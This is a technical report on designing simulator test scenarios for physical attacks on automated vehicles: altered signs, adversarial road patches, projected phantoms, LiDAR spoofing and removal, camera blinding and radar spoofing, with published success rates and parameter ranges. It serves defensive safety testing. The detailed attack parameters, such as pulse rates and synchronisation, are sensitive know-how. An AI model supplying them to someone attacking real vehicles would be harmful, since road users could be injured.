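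This describes the result of a perfect attack. A complete car appears at once, with as many points as the sensor model assigns to a real one. OpenSCENARIO has no attribute for the number or arrangement of the false points, the laser's power, the attacker's distance or the share of pulses that miss. The false car is also an entity like any other, so the simulator may report a collision when the ADS drives through it. The tester has to exclude such collisions from the result.

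OpenSCENARIO files do not define sensors, so the scenario's author and the simulator's provider have to agree on names such as `lidar`. If the simulator calls the sensor `lidar_front`, the fragment may do nothing. In *General scope of OpenSCENARIO*, a comment on a draft, Biehn explained that sensors are kept out of scenarios because a scenario is easier to exchange if it contains nothing specific to the vehicle under test, and that in a consumer safety test it does not matter whether a car has radar as well as cameras.

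Biehn's principle is a good rule for ordinary traffic, but an attack on a LiDAR is meaningless for a car without one. Each catalogue entry must therefore name the type of sensor. It can still follow the principle by leaving the sensor's position, range and resolution in the description of the vehicle.

To describe the laser pulses themselves, an author needs an extension. The XML form has `CustomCommandAction`, which takes two pieces of free text, a type and a command:

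```xml
<UserDefinedAction>
  <CustomCommandAction type="lidarSpoof">
    points=60 distance=12 duration=2
  </CustomCommandAction>
</UserDefinedAction>
```

ASAM's *Class CustomCommandAction* leaves the meaning of both texts to a contract between the author and the simulator's provider. A standard XML checker would accept the fragment even if the author had misspelled `points` as `ponts` or meant feet instead of metres.

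The DSL is better in this respect, because a user-defined action can have typed fields:

```
actor lidar_spoofer:
    distance_to_road: length

action lidar_spoofer.inject_points:
    target: vehicle
    point_count: uint
    apparent_distance: length
    keep(point_count in [20..200])
    keep(apparent_distance in [5m..20m])
```

The software can now reject a misspelt field or a distance without a unit, and it can vary the number of points just as it varies a car's speed. ASAM's *8.8 Movement actions* explicitly allows users to create their own actions. But the fragment only names the attack's parameters, and somebody still has to write the code that adds points to the simulated LiDAR data. The ranges are placeholders until an entry can take them from published measurements of real spoofers.

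The DSL may also be less suited than the XML form to a quick test of the effect because, according to ASAM, version 2.0.0 of the DSL had no direct equivalent of `VisibilityAction`. Later versions may have added one.

Whoever writes the missing code has to decide where the false signal enters the simulation, and there are at least three possibilities:

- The code can add light pulses in front of the simulated LiDAR. The sensor model then decides whether to accept them, so the test includes any defence in the sensor, such as a check of pulse timing.
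- It can add points to the LiDAR's output. This skips the sensor's own defences but still tests whether the perception software recognises the points as a car.
- It can add a finished car to the list of detected objects. This tests only how the ADS reacts once its perception has failed.

A vehicle might pass the first version and fail the third, although all three could use the same `lidarSpoof` command. The catalogue entry should therefore specify where the attack enters as precisely as it specifies the number of points.

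### One file, different attacks

The documentation of three simulation tools shows how they handle these two elements in practice. TIER IV's *OpenSCENARIO Support* describes a simulator for the open-source driving software Autoware and is based on version 1.2 of the standard. CARLA's *OpenSCENARIO Support* describes the scenario tool of a simulator popular in research and is based on version 1.0. Eclipse openPASS's *Mapping of OpenSCENARIO Actions* covers an open-source platform for traffic simulation.

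| Tool | `VisibilityAction` | `CustomCommandAction` |
|---|---|---|
| TIER IV | Unsupported | Runs the text as a command on the computer's operating system |
| CARLA | Unsupported | Starts an additional script |
| openPASS | Not implemented | Forwards the command as a custom OSI message |

The documentation for the three simulators doesn't list support for `VisibilityAction`, the standard element closest to spoofing. The documentation may be out of date, and commercial simulators may support it. Still, using `VisibilityAction` because it is standard would not make a catalogue entry portable.

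The custom command is no safer, because each tool handles it differently. With the fragment above, TIER IV's tool would look for a program called `lidarSpoof` on the computer and pass it the three values. CARLA's tool requires the type to contain the full command for starting a script, so the type would have to be changed. openPASS sends the command in a message type meant for actions of traffic participants, and a LiDAR model would need additional code to receive it. TIER IV advises anyone writing portable scenarios to avoid custom commands as far as possible.

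Its method also creates a security problem for a shared catalogue, because a scenario file that can run any command on the computer can also delete files. TIER IV warns about destructive commands. If outsiders may submit entries, the maintainers have to read every custom command in an entry before they publish it.

Differences between simulators can produce an obvious error, a missing attack or a different attack. An obvious error takes an afternoon to fix. A missing attack is worse, because the ADS drives through the scenario undisturbed and passes. A different attack is the hardest to notice. For example, two laboratories might each write a program for the `lidarSpoof` command. One arranges the 60 points like the back of a car, and the other scatters them at random. The ADS brakes in the first laboratory and ignores the points as noise in the second, but both laboratories report a result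 for the same version of the same file.

Some variation between simulators would remain even without extensions. ASAM warns that their results will not necessarily match, however clear the scenario is, because the standard does not cover vehicle dynamics or environmental models. These differences usually concern the size of an effect, such as how quickly a car slows down on a wet road, whereas for a custom command the standard does not define what the effect should be.

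A catalogue can limit the damage by publishing a definition of each extension and a reference result alongside the scenario file. The definition needs to give the units, the coordinate system and the point at which the signal enters the simulation. For the spoofer, the reference result could be 60 additional points per scan, 12 m ahead of the LiDAR, for two seconds, in an otherwise empty scene. A laboratory would reproduce this result before testing any ADS. If the reference included the positions of the points, a laboratory whose simulator scattered them at random would notice the difference. Reproducing the result only shows that the simulator runs the attack as described. The sensor model must be validated separately to establish whether the description matches a real laser.

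If the attack does not run, the test should end without a verdict on the vehicle. TIER IV's tool already distinguishes a failure of the driving software from an error in the scenario or the simulator. An unknown `lidarSpoof` command is a scenario or simulator error and should never result in a passed test.

Extensions also take work to write and maintain. Ten signal attacks on four simulators would need 40 programs, and somebody would have to recheck each one after an update. If all four simulators exchange LiDAR data through OSI, one program per attack could add the false points to the messages, so ten would be enough. But the points would then enter after the sensor model, and the test would no longer show whether the LiDAR itself can reject false pulses. It seems reasonable to start with the shared programs and simulate individual pulses only for vehicles whose manufacturers rely on defences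 in the sensor.

### Scenic as an alternative

Scenic, a scenario programming language that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, resembles the DSL in that an author describes a scene with constraints and the software generates concrete cases from it. The main difference is that Scenic is probabilistic. The expression `Range(22, 34)` draws a speed uniformly at random, while a range in the DSL only limits which values can be chosen. Random draws are better suited to modelling weather and ordinary traffic than attacks, because an attacker who has tried several lengths of tape will use the one that worked.

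Scenic builds on Python, so a researcher can define a spoofer as a new class and write the code for its effect in the same language. This is convenient for developing an attack in one laboratory, but the code that changes the sensor data still has to match a particular simulator, so the portability problem remains. For a catalogue that regulators and manufacturers share, OpenSCENARIO has the advantage that an industry body maintains it and that many simulation tools can already read at least part of it.

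## Entries for altered signs, road markings and projected images

An OpenSCENARIO file can store a range for the approach speed or the length of a piece of tape, but the numbers have to come from experiments. Researchers have published many measurements for signs, fewer for road markings and the fewest for projected images. Almost all of these come from laboratory software or driver-assistance systems, so they are only starting points for an ADS.

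### Stickers on signs in the laboratory

An altered sign can cause a vehicle's software to miss a real sign (a hiding attack), detect a sign that does not exist (an appearing attack), or misread one sign as another, as with McAfee's tape.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attached black and white stickers to a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They photographed the sign from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 m away and up to 60° to the side. They then filmed it with a smartphone from a car moving at up to 20 mph (32 km/h) and checked every tenth frame. One arrangement of stickers misled the classifier in all 15 photographs and in 84.8% of the frames. A similar arrangement misled another classifier in 12 of the 15 photographs and in 87.5% of the frames. An image counted only if the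 classifier read the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle, a check that serves the same purpose as a base run.

From about 3 m away, one classifier misclassified the sign head-on and at 30° but classified it correctly at 15°, so the effect did not change steadily with the angle. A tester therefore cannot assume that angles within a range will give the same result as the two ends.

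The distances were short for a driving test. A car at 50 km/h needs about 16 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², so it should already be braking when it is 12 m from a stop sign. Eykholt and colleagues also had full knowledge of the classifiers and cropped each image by hand around the sign. When a program chose the crop partly at random, the share of images read as the intended speed limit fell to 70% for one classifier and 60% for the other.

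A vehicle first has to find the sign in the whole camera image, using software called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported the result stated in its title. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cited that result as a limit of the early stickers, although Eykholt and colleagues had by then extended their method to one detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed speed-limit signs consistently misled a commercial system in real driving, but this result also covered only one product.

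### Tests on four production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs and one recognised both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. The team reproduced three published methods, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and used each to generate patterns on two publicly available detectors. Two of the 30 resulting combinations succeeded, both hiding the stop sign from the same car in all three runs.

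Published success rates predicted these results poorly. In the original papers, the three methods misled unfamiliar software 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8% of the time. The method with the highest rate failed against every car, while the other two each succeeded once. A maintainer who chose attacks for a catalogue by published success rate would therefore have picked the least effective of the three.

With only three runs per combination, a pattern that works on 63% of approaches would still fail all three about 5% of the time, so some of the 28 failures may be patterns that work some of the time. Wang and colleagues considered this unlikely because the software has several chances to detect the sign on each approach. They also pointed out that 30 runs per pattern would take at least ten hours, and the daylight would change completely during that time.

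The team drove only at 5 mph (8 km/h), on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons at 25,000–30,000 lux. The results therefore don't support a range for dusk, rain or headlights.

### How a memory for signs changes the result

The team parked in front of a sign, displayed it for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the detected sign in memory until they had passed its position, however long it had been out of sight.

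With such a memory, a single correct detection defeats a hiding attack, and a single false detection is enough for an appearing attack. Wang and colleagues expressed this as a formula. Suppose the car can first detect a clean sign at distance d, drives at speed v and needs time t to detect and store a sign. It then has m = d/(vt) chances to store the sign. If the attack succeeds at each chance with probability x, then over the whole approach

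P(hiding succeeds) = x^m and P(appearing succeeds) = 1 − (1 − x)^m.

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, a hiding attack succeeds in 3% of approaches and an appearing attack in 97%. For real patterns, the team measured x separately for each 5 metres of distance. Eykholt and colleagues' method hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but the formula gave a success rate of only 6.6% for a whole approach. UC Irvine (2025) quoted the lead researcher as saying that the memory made it "much easier than we expected" to fake a stop sign.

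The formula also implies that slow tests can be misleading. If d is 50 m and t is one second, a car at 8 km/h has about 22 chances to store the sign, while a car at 56 km/h has about three. A pattern that hides the sign with 90% probability at each chance would succeed on about 10% of the slow approaches and 73% of the fast ones. A hiding attack that failed on the car park roof might therefore work at road speed. For appearing attacks, a slow test instead exaggerates the danger.

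Memory probably explains only part of the outcome on the four cars, since the car without it resisted all six attacks on stop signs and the two successes were on a car that had it. The formula also treats the chances as independent from one moment to the next, although the same sticker in the same light is likely to keep having a similar effect. If so, the true success rate of hiding attacks is higher than the calculated one.

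In the earlier OpenSCENARIO example, a 60 km/h sign is taped to look like 80 km/h. The ADS may read 80 from far away and 60 from close up, and Wang and colleagues left open which reading counts. The attack succeeds if the ADS keeps the first reading and fails if later readings replace it. The test record should therefore contain the reading at each distance and the speed limit that the ADS adopts when it passes the sign.

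Stored maps can also help a car resist such attacks, but no map contained the signs on the car park roof, so the cars there could not have used one. In The Drive's *Research shows how self-driving AI can be hijacked*, the camera supplier Mobileye said that its full system gives less weight to a sign that seems new and that other vehicles have not obeyed. This would help against a fake sign on a familiar road, but less at roadworks, where genuine signs are new too.

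The table sets the published values beside draft ranges for an entry. The draft ranges are proposals.

| Parameter | Published values | Draft range |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Stop sign 76 cm high; 25 mph limit sign | Every type and size in the ODD that affects speed or right of way |
| Start of the approach | 76 m (Eykholt and colleagues); about 50 m (Wang and colleagues) | Beyond the distance at which the ADS recognises the clean sign |
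| Viewing angle | 0–60°, but above 30° only from 1.5 m | 0–30° in steps of 5° |
| Approach speed | Up to 32 km/h; 8 km/h | From 30 km/h to the highest speed the ODD allows on that road |
| Light | 25,000–30,000 lux | The same, plus overcast, dusk, and night with headlights |
| Time in view | One second was enough for storage | One second to the whole approach |
| Stored map | Sign absent | Sign absent; true sign present |

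The time the sign is in view needs its own row because a lorry or a bend can hide the sign for most of the approach. The vehicle then has fewer chances to detect it, which makes a hiding attack easier.

### Patches and false lines on the road

A lane-centring system finds the lane lines in the camera image, calculates a path midway between them and steers along it. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed patches that look like dirty road repairs and make the detected lines bend to one side. The patches left the real lane lines visible and used only shades of grey darker than the lines.

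Unlike a sticker on a sign, a patch on the road has to keep working while the car reacts to it. OpenPilot, an open-source driving system, limits how fast the steering wheel can turn, so one misread image moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 mm at 45 mph (72 km/h). As the car begins to drift, its camera sees the patch from a new position. Researchers attacking OpenPilot therefore simulated the car's path, adjusted recorded camera images to match it, and then calculated a pattern that worked over the whole sequence.

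The patches were tested in 80 scenarios, with one attack to the left and one to the right on each of 40 recorded drives, half of them on highways. An attack counted as successful if it moved the car 0.735 m sideways on a highway, or 0.285 m on a local road, within 2.5 seconds. With patches 5.4 m wide and 24–36 m long, at least 97.5% of the attacks succeeded, on average in about 0.9 seconds.

Patch length made a large difference. For comparison, the team also tried every straight white line that would fit in the same area and kept the best one.

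| Length of the altered area | Success with a calculated patch | Success with a white line |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 3% |
| 18 m | 83% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 54% |

The white lines appeared alongside real lane lines, which could counteract their effect. Sato and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers at Tencent used white stickers less than 5 m long to lead a Tesla along a false lane on an unmarked stretch of road. An entry has to specify whether the road has lane lines and how worn they are, because false lines are a harder test for the vehicle on an unmarked road.

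Patch length also has to vary together with speed. A car at 100 km/h crosses a 36 m patch in 1.3 seconds and a 12 m patch in 0.4 seconds, so a short patch on a fast road leaves little time for the error to build up. The car's starting position in the lane mattered less in the published simulation. The car started from nine positions across the lane and two distances, and it hit a barrier or an oncoming lorry every time, but the patch in that test was 70 m long.

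The success criterion needs changes before a catalogue can use it for an ADS. The 2.5-second limit is an average driver's reaction time, which makes sense for a system with a driver ready to take over. For an ADS, leaving the lane after four seconds is as much a failure as leaving it after one. The sideways distance should depend on the vehicle, because 0.735 m fits a vehicle about 2.1 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane, while a car 1.85 m wide has 0.875 m on each side. A simpler pass criterion is that no wheel crosses the lane line at any time.

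The team in this study printed a road and a patch at a scale of 1:12 and filmed them with OpenPilot's own camera, but did not drive a real car over a real patch. Without the patch, the system steered 0.9° to the right. With it, the system steered 20–24° to the left at 12 light levels between 15 and 1,210 lux. The top of this range corresponds to an overcast midday, and the light in the sign tests on the car park roof was at least 20 times brighter. Sunshine is beyond this evidence, so an entry that includes it should label the light range above 1,210 lux "judgement".

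Sato and colleagues fed false lane data directly into the software on a Toyota Camry travelling at 28 mph (45 km/h). The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. Its automatic emergency braking never intervened. This result supports a base scenario with an obstacle next to the lane, but it cannot show whether a printed patch would have produced the same false data on that road.

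### Projected images

In the phantom experiments by Nassi and colleagues, the Tesla Model X braked for a projected pedestrian and registered a projected car as real. The Mobileye 630 issued false notifications about projected road signs. The Mobileye result covers only recognition, because a notification does not indicate how an ADS would drive.

The display times in the draft record are 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye and 0.42 seconds for the Tesla. At a common camera rate of 20 images per second, these correspond to two or three camera images and about eight. To find another system's threshold, a tester should therefore increase the display time in steps of one camera image, or 0.05 seconds, up to about half a second. Longer times are less useful for testing recognition, but a tester can use them to check whether the ADS keeps braking for as long as the image is displayed.

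A car that stores signs by position could respond to a projected stop sign after the projector is off, so the tester should keep recording until the vehicle has passed the sign's position. The shortest display in the memory tests by Wang and colleagues was one second, so it is unclear whether a car would store a sign shown for an eighth of a second.

Projection distance is the least supported value in the record, because the project page of Nassi and colleagues does not give one. A tester who measures the size and brightness of the image directly does not need it. The record still needs a range for the distance from the car to the image, because that distance determines how large the figure appears to the camera.

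Projections and stickers need different light, so it makes little sense to test both under the same list of lighting conditions. Even on a small image, a 100-lumen projector adds only 50 lux, about 0.2% of the daylight in the sign tests. For projections, the ratio of the image's light to the surrounding light is a better parameter than either value alone.

In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector* (2021), Nassi, Nassi and colleagues varied the colour, shape, size and projection speed of false signs, and the surrounding light. The Mobileye 630 PRO rejected signs with the wrong shape but accepted signs with the wrong colours. *bAdvertisement* (2022) confirmed that this product ignored colour and found that it also ignored context, using printed advertisements that the camera detected as traffic signs. An entry should therefore include signs in unusual colours and places, even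 if a person would dismiss them. A printed advertisement has no display time and doesn't need darkness, so it can be tested over the same light and speed ranges as the sign entry.

The defence that Nassi and colleagues proposed in 2020 suggests further parameters. It combines four neural networks that judge an object's light, context, surface and depth, and in their tests it reached a true-positive rate of 0.994 with no false positives. An ADS might rely on only one of these cues, such as brickwork showing through a projected figure. Tests that used only a plain white wall would not exercise that check, so the entry should vary the surface as well.

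The tests on full-size vehicles are now six years old, and there is no known published repetition on a production car from 2025 or 2026. The simulation study *PHANTOM* is more recent, but its success rate is the share of camera frames in which the software misclassified an object, so it does not show that a car would brake. Newer systems may also behave differently. Mobileye described to The Drive a majority vote among camera, radar and LiDAR, which should prevent a car from reacting to a projected pedestrian. The Tesla in the 2020 tests braked based on the camera alone.

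### Fixed pattern, generating method or limit

An entry can prescribe one printed pattern, prescribe a method for generating a pattern for each vehicle, or only limit the altered area and let testers try anything within that limit.

The tests on the four production cars are a strong argument against using a fixed pattern, even though one is easy to repeat and gives comparable results. Most patterns failed on most cars, so a pass would show little more than that the pattern did not work on that car's software. Even the two successful methods each worked with the pattern from only one of the two detectors. An attacker can also vary the pattern during the attack, which a single picture cannot represent. In *Embodied Adversarial Attack*, Sun, Huang and Wei (2023) used a simulator to study a beam of light on a traffic sign, with a program that adjusts the beam's angle, width and colour as the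 vehicle approaches.

Prescribing a generating method solves part of this problem, because each vehicle then faces a pattern calculated for it. But different teams can get different results from the same method. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild three attack methods from the papers and the original researchers' advice, because none of the three teams had published their code. One rebuilt attack succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% in the original paper, while the other two came within three percentage points of the original results. Results also depend on access to the vehicle's software. The road patches of Sato and colleagues succeeded at least 90% of the time on the OpenPilot version for which the team had calculated them, but only 63% of the time on average when transferred to another version. A manufacturer could also defend against one named method without making its vehicle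 more robust to others.

A limit does not depend on how the attacker finds the pattern, so it stays valid when somebody publishes a better method. Testers can check it with a ruler. For road patches, the table above also suggests that length is a reasonable measure of severity. A larger sticker on a sign is not always worse, so the limit for signs should also cover colour and brightness. People must still be able to read the sign, because no vehicle should fail for missing one that is completely painted over. The serious objection is that nobody can try every permitted pattern, so a laboratory that searches for an hour will pass more vehicles than one that searches for a week.

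Entries for calculated patterns on signs and roads work best when they limit the size of the alteration and set a minimum search for effective patterns. As an illustration, an entry might allow changes to 10% of the sign's face and require testers to generate at least 200 candidate patterns, using at least two named methods and access to the vehicle's own software. Testers would screen the candidates on the camera and take the most effective ones to the track. The vehicle fails if any pattern works there. Testers should always report a pass with the number of patterns tried. The named methods need published reference code so that different laboratories run the same search.

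Fake signs and projected people require less searching for an effective image. When Wang and colleagues applied their formula to fake stop signs, patterns made with the method of Eykholt and colleagues succeeded in 98.2% of approaches. A refinement meant to make the patterns work over more distances raised this to 100%. For a projected pedestrian, an ordinary picture is enough. The entry can therefore specify a small set of pictures and use the test runs to vary distance, light and display time. The maintainers could keep some of the pictures unpublished so that manufacturers cannot train their software on the whole set.

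Tape on a sign's digit has only a few parameters, such as length, width and position, which a tester can vary in regular steps. It needs no calculated pattern or fixed picture.

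## Entries for sensor spoofing and blinding

LiDAR, radar and ultrasonic sensors rely on echoes, so an attacker can deceive them with a false echo. Cameras and satellite receivers only receive signals, which an attacker can overwhelm or imitate. An entry for any of these attacks has to describe a signal or its consequences, because the attack leaves no tape or picture on the road for a tester to photograph.

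### How false light pulses change LiDAR data

A LiDAR calculates distance as d = c·Δt/2, where c is the speed of light and Δt is the time between sending a pulse and receiving its reflection. The Velodyne VLP-16, the LiDAR used in most early experiments, detects echoes for about 667 nanoseconds after each pulse, which corresponds to a range of 100 m.

To inject a false point, an attacker sends a pulse that arrives within this waiting time and is stronger than the real echo. The LiDAR assigns the point to the direction it is measuring at that moment. The attacker can therefore move a point nearer or farther along the beam, but not sideways. To draw a recognisable shape, the attacker must know when the LiDAR will measure each direction, which is called synchronisation.

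Two features of newer LiDARs hinder spoofing. Timing randomisation varies when the sensor emits each pulse. Pulse fingerprinting marks the sensor's pulses, apparently by sending them in pairs with a set interval, so that the sensor can reject echoes with the wrong interval. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs from disturbing one another, not for security.

An attacker can remove an object from the LiDAR's view by moving its points elsewhere. If the attacker synchronises their pulses with the LiDAR, they can move the points so close to the sensor that it discards them as unreliable. High-frequency removal needs no synchronisation. The attacker sends pulses faster than the LiDAR does, so a false pulse arrives at a random moment during nearly every measurement in the affected sector. A pedestrian's points then scatter over random distances, and the detection software no longer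 recognises the pedestrian.

### From 60 false points to more than 6,000

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make Baidu's open-source driving software Apollo detect a false obstacle about 5 m ahead. They could affect only an 8° sector, and simple shapes such as a wall never produced an obstacle. Patterns calculated to exploit the detector succeeded 30% of the time, and searching more broadly for patterns raised the rate to about 75%. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacle made a moving vehicle brake suddenly and kept another stopped at a traffic light.

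That attack used about 60 points. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reached 200 points, and *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) injected more than 6,000 over more than 80°. The back of a nearby car needs about 2,000 points over 15°, so an attacker can now reproduce the car's shape directly and no longer needs a pattern that exploits one detector.

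The study covered nine LiDARs and reported injection results for seven.

| LiDAR | Relevant feature | False points | Share of points altered in the affected sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | Predictable scan | 6,523 | 98.5% |
| VLP-32c | Fires two pulses at once | 9,711 | 82.9% |
| Horizon | Timing randomisation | 19,182 | 79.9% |
| Helios | Timing randomisation | 3,203 | 19.4% |
| L515 | Timing randomisation | 321 | 0.1% |
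| XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | 2.1% |
| OS1-32 | Timing randomisation, unusual wavelength | 28 | 43.8%, in a sector under 1° wide |

The team could choose the shape of the false object only on the VLP-16, so the largest number of false points does not make the most convincing object. On the VLP-32c, false points always appeared in pairs at the same distance, and on the newer sensors they landed at random. An entry that prescribes a neatly drawn car therefore describes an attack that worked on only one of these seven sensors.

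Even on the VLP-16, single points were off by about 10 cm along the beam, and the whole shape jumped by about 35 cm between scans. Sato and colleagues modelled both errors as normal distributions with those standard deviations, so that a tester can apply them to simulated points. An earlier model, based on intuition, had overestimated the errors and gave very different success rates.

The detection software matters as much as the sensor. The team simulated the timing randomisation of five LiDARs and fed the resulting points to versions of one detector trained on different datasets. The version trained on nuScenes still detected the false car every time, whereas the version trained on Apollo's data detected it 10% of the time on average. A laboratory therefore cannot infer a vehicle's result from the LiDAR's data sheet.

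In an outdoor test of a high-frequency removal attack, Apollo's detector missed five real cars for more than ten seconds. In the team's model, fingerprinting cut the success of removal by 63% on average, but that of injection by only 3%. The effect on injection was small because a detector can recognise a car from 100 points. A catalogue should therefore not count a pass on one attack as a pass on the other.

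### Attacks on a moving car

The attacks described so far worked at distances of up to 10 m. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on a car travelling at up to 60 km/h, starting from 110 m away. A person drove the car, and the pedestrian the attack was meant to hide stood 2 m beside the lane for safety. The team made four runs at each of six speeds.

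At 60 km/h, high-frequency removal against a Livox Horizon hid the pedestrian every time at 30–70 m, 96% of the time at 20–30 m and 85% of the time below 20 m. The braking distance used for comparison, 20 m, leaves out reaction time. With one second to react, the car needs about 37 m to stop, so the attack kept the pedestrian hidden until the car was too close to stop in time. Higher speed did not weaken the attack.

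For LiDARs with fingerprinting, the team raised the pulse rate from about 1 million to 15–24 million per second and fired the pulses mainly when the LiDAR was scanning the target. The attacker needs to know the scan's timing only roughly, which the team calls weak synchronisation. In stationary tests, the attack removed 96–100% of the points in a sector 20° wide, compared with at most about 20% for ordinary high-frequency removal. On the XT32, widening the sector to 60° reduced the share removed to 38%. A test scenario that combined the highest removal rate with the widest sector would therefore represent an attack that nobody has demonstrated.

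The results at 60 km/h for the Hesai AT128, a fingerprinting LiDAR, also show why base runs are necessary. The attack succeeded every time beyond 40 m and half the time at 20–30 m. But without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian only about half the time at 20–40 m, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure at those distances was due to the attack and how much to the detector.

At 60 km/h, injecting false points worked only against a LiDAR with a predictable scan. A false wall averaged about 1,000 points when the car was 20–30 m away, but only about 250 at 50–60 m.

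The team also attacked a small vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car. Under the removal attack, it hit the car at 5 km/h. Under the injection attack, it braked from 15 km/h to a stop in front of a wall that did not exist and stayed there until the attack ended. These runs link the attack to the vehicle's behaviour, but at much lower speeds than the runs with the human driver. Testing an ADS at 60 km/h would extend the evidence.

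### Attacks on the vehicle's position

A vehicle can also use LiDAR to locate itself by matching the current point cloud to a map or earlier scans. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on three such localisation programs on a small robot vehicle. Removal attacks caused position errors of 4.2, 6.1 and 8.4 m, and injection attacks caused errors of 2.8, 4.1 and 4.8 m. By the thresholds from the road-patch research, a deviation of 0.29 m is enough to reach the lane line on a local road, and 0.74 m is enough on a highway.

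Injection was the stronger attack in the team's simulations, but with real equipment it could inject only 8–10 of the LiDAR's 32 layers of points. A simulated entry that assumes all 32 would overstate the attack's strength. The robot also located itself by LiDAR alone, so the robot's errors do not carry over to an ADS that checks its position against wheel sensors or satellites.

The effect of the attack depended heavily on where it took place. In one program, simulated removal caused an average error of about 0.2 m when the surroundings had distinctive features in all directions, and 8.8 m when the useful features lay in one direction. The base scenario for such an entry therefore has to describe buildings, trees and open ground as carefully as traffic.

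*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to streets and indoor spaces full of features. The false points formed a flat wall or a corner and moved between 1 and 50 m from the LiDAR over five seconds, or about 1 m per scan at ten scans a second. Their speed is limited because localisation software ignores points that have moved too far since the last scan. The paper's defence compares the LiDAR position with motion sensor data and detected the position errors caused by the attack with more than 90% accuracy, so an entry should record whether the vehicle has such a check.

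### Wider ranges and new parameters

When a new paper appears, the maintainers must decide whether to change a number in an entry or add a field. The table shows which of these changes the LiDAR research calls for.

| Work | Range that it widened | Parameter that it added |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* | False points: from 60 to 200 | None |
| Sato and colleagues, nine LiDARs | False points: to over 6,000; sector: from 8° to over 80° | Position errors; pulse rate for attacks without synchronisation |
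| Sato and colleagues, moving car | Attacker's distance: from 15 to 110 m; speed: from 5 to 60 km/h | Weak synchronisation |
| Nagata and colleagues, fixed false wall | None | Surroundings; position error as a result |
| Nagata and colleagues, moving false wall | None | Shape and movement of the false points |

Some newer attacks do not use a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) covers mirrors, and an entry for them would need the mirror's size and angle. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) uses electromagnetic interference, which can disturb the LiDAR's receiving circuit, its internal monitoring sensors or the parts that steer the beam. This attack would be described by field strength and frequency instead of optical parameters, so a separate entry makes more sense than another row in the laser entry.

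The following ranges for laser attacks are proposals. Most limits come from the experiments above, but the durations for injection and the lower limits for removal are based on judgement.

| Parameter | Injecting an object | Removing an object |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronisation | Full; only for LiDARs with a predictable scan | None, or weak for LiDARs with fingerprinting |
| Number of points | 200–7,000 false points | 80–100% of the real points in the sector |
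| Width of the sector | 3–80° | 20–80°, or 20° with weak synchronisation |
| Spread | 10 cm per point, 35 cm for the whole shape | Random distances |
| Distance from the ADS to the object | 5–60 m | 10–70 m |
| Vehicle speed | Up to 60 km/h | Up to 60 km/h |
| Duration | 0.1–5 s | 1–15 s |

In a removal attack on lidar, the spread of the spoofed points depends on the attacker's pulse rate f. The model by Sato and colleagues scatters the points evenly between zero and c/(2f), where c is the speed of light. This range is 150 m at 1 million pulses per second and 10 m at 15 million, so a tester should not reuse point clouds from an attack at one rate for an attack at the other.

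### Blinding a camera

A strong light can saturate part of the image and make the camera's automatic exposure darken the rest, so even a pedestrian far from the lamp can disappear from the image.

An entry should specify how much light reaches the camera lens, not the power of the lamp. The light from a small lamp falls with the square of the distance, so a lamp that produces 100 lux at the lens from 40 m away produces 1,600 lux from 10 m. The entry should also give the surrounding light, the angle between the lamp and the camera's line of sight, the duration and the wavelength. For infrared light, the tester should measure watts per square metre instead of lux, because lux is weighted by the sensitivity of the human eye, which can't see infrared.

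The entry also needs a flicker rate. Many cameras read an image line by line, so a rapidly flickering light affects only some lines and leaves stripes in the image. In *They See Me Rollin'*, Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) produced these stripes on seven cameras, from cheap networked models to semi-professional surveillance cameras. With suitable settings, the stripes hid up to 75% of the objects that detection software would otherwise have found, and common measures of image distortion did not reveal the attack. The width of the stripes depends on the camera's exposure time, so the same flicker can have different effects at noon and at dusk. Automotive cameras may also react differently from the seven tested.

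Testers cannot expect a blinded camera to detect a pedestrian, so a fair pass criterion is that the ADS detects the loss and uses its other sensors to slow down or stop safely. The tester should combine the light with an obstacle in some runs, and with an empty road ahead and a car following behind in others, because an ADS that brakes at full force whenever the sun is low would also be dangerous. Sound that disturbs a camera's image stabiliser needs a separate entry.

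### Radar and ultrasonic sensors

A typical automotive radar sends a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is sending a higher frequency, and the difference between the two gives the object's distance. Small changes in the echo from one sweep to the next give its speed. To fake a car convincingly, an attacker has to make the distance and speed consistent. If the false car's distance shrinks by 10 m every second while its measured relative speed is zero, tracking software can reject it.

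The parameters for a false radar object are its distance, speed and direction, whether the distance and speed are consistent, its strength compared with a real echo, and its duration. For jamming, the tester specifies the strength of the noise and the share of the radar's frequency band that it covers.

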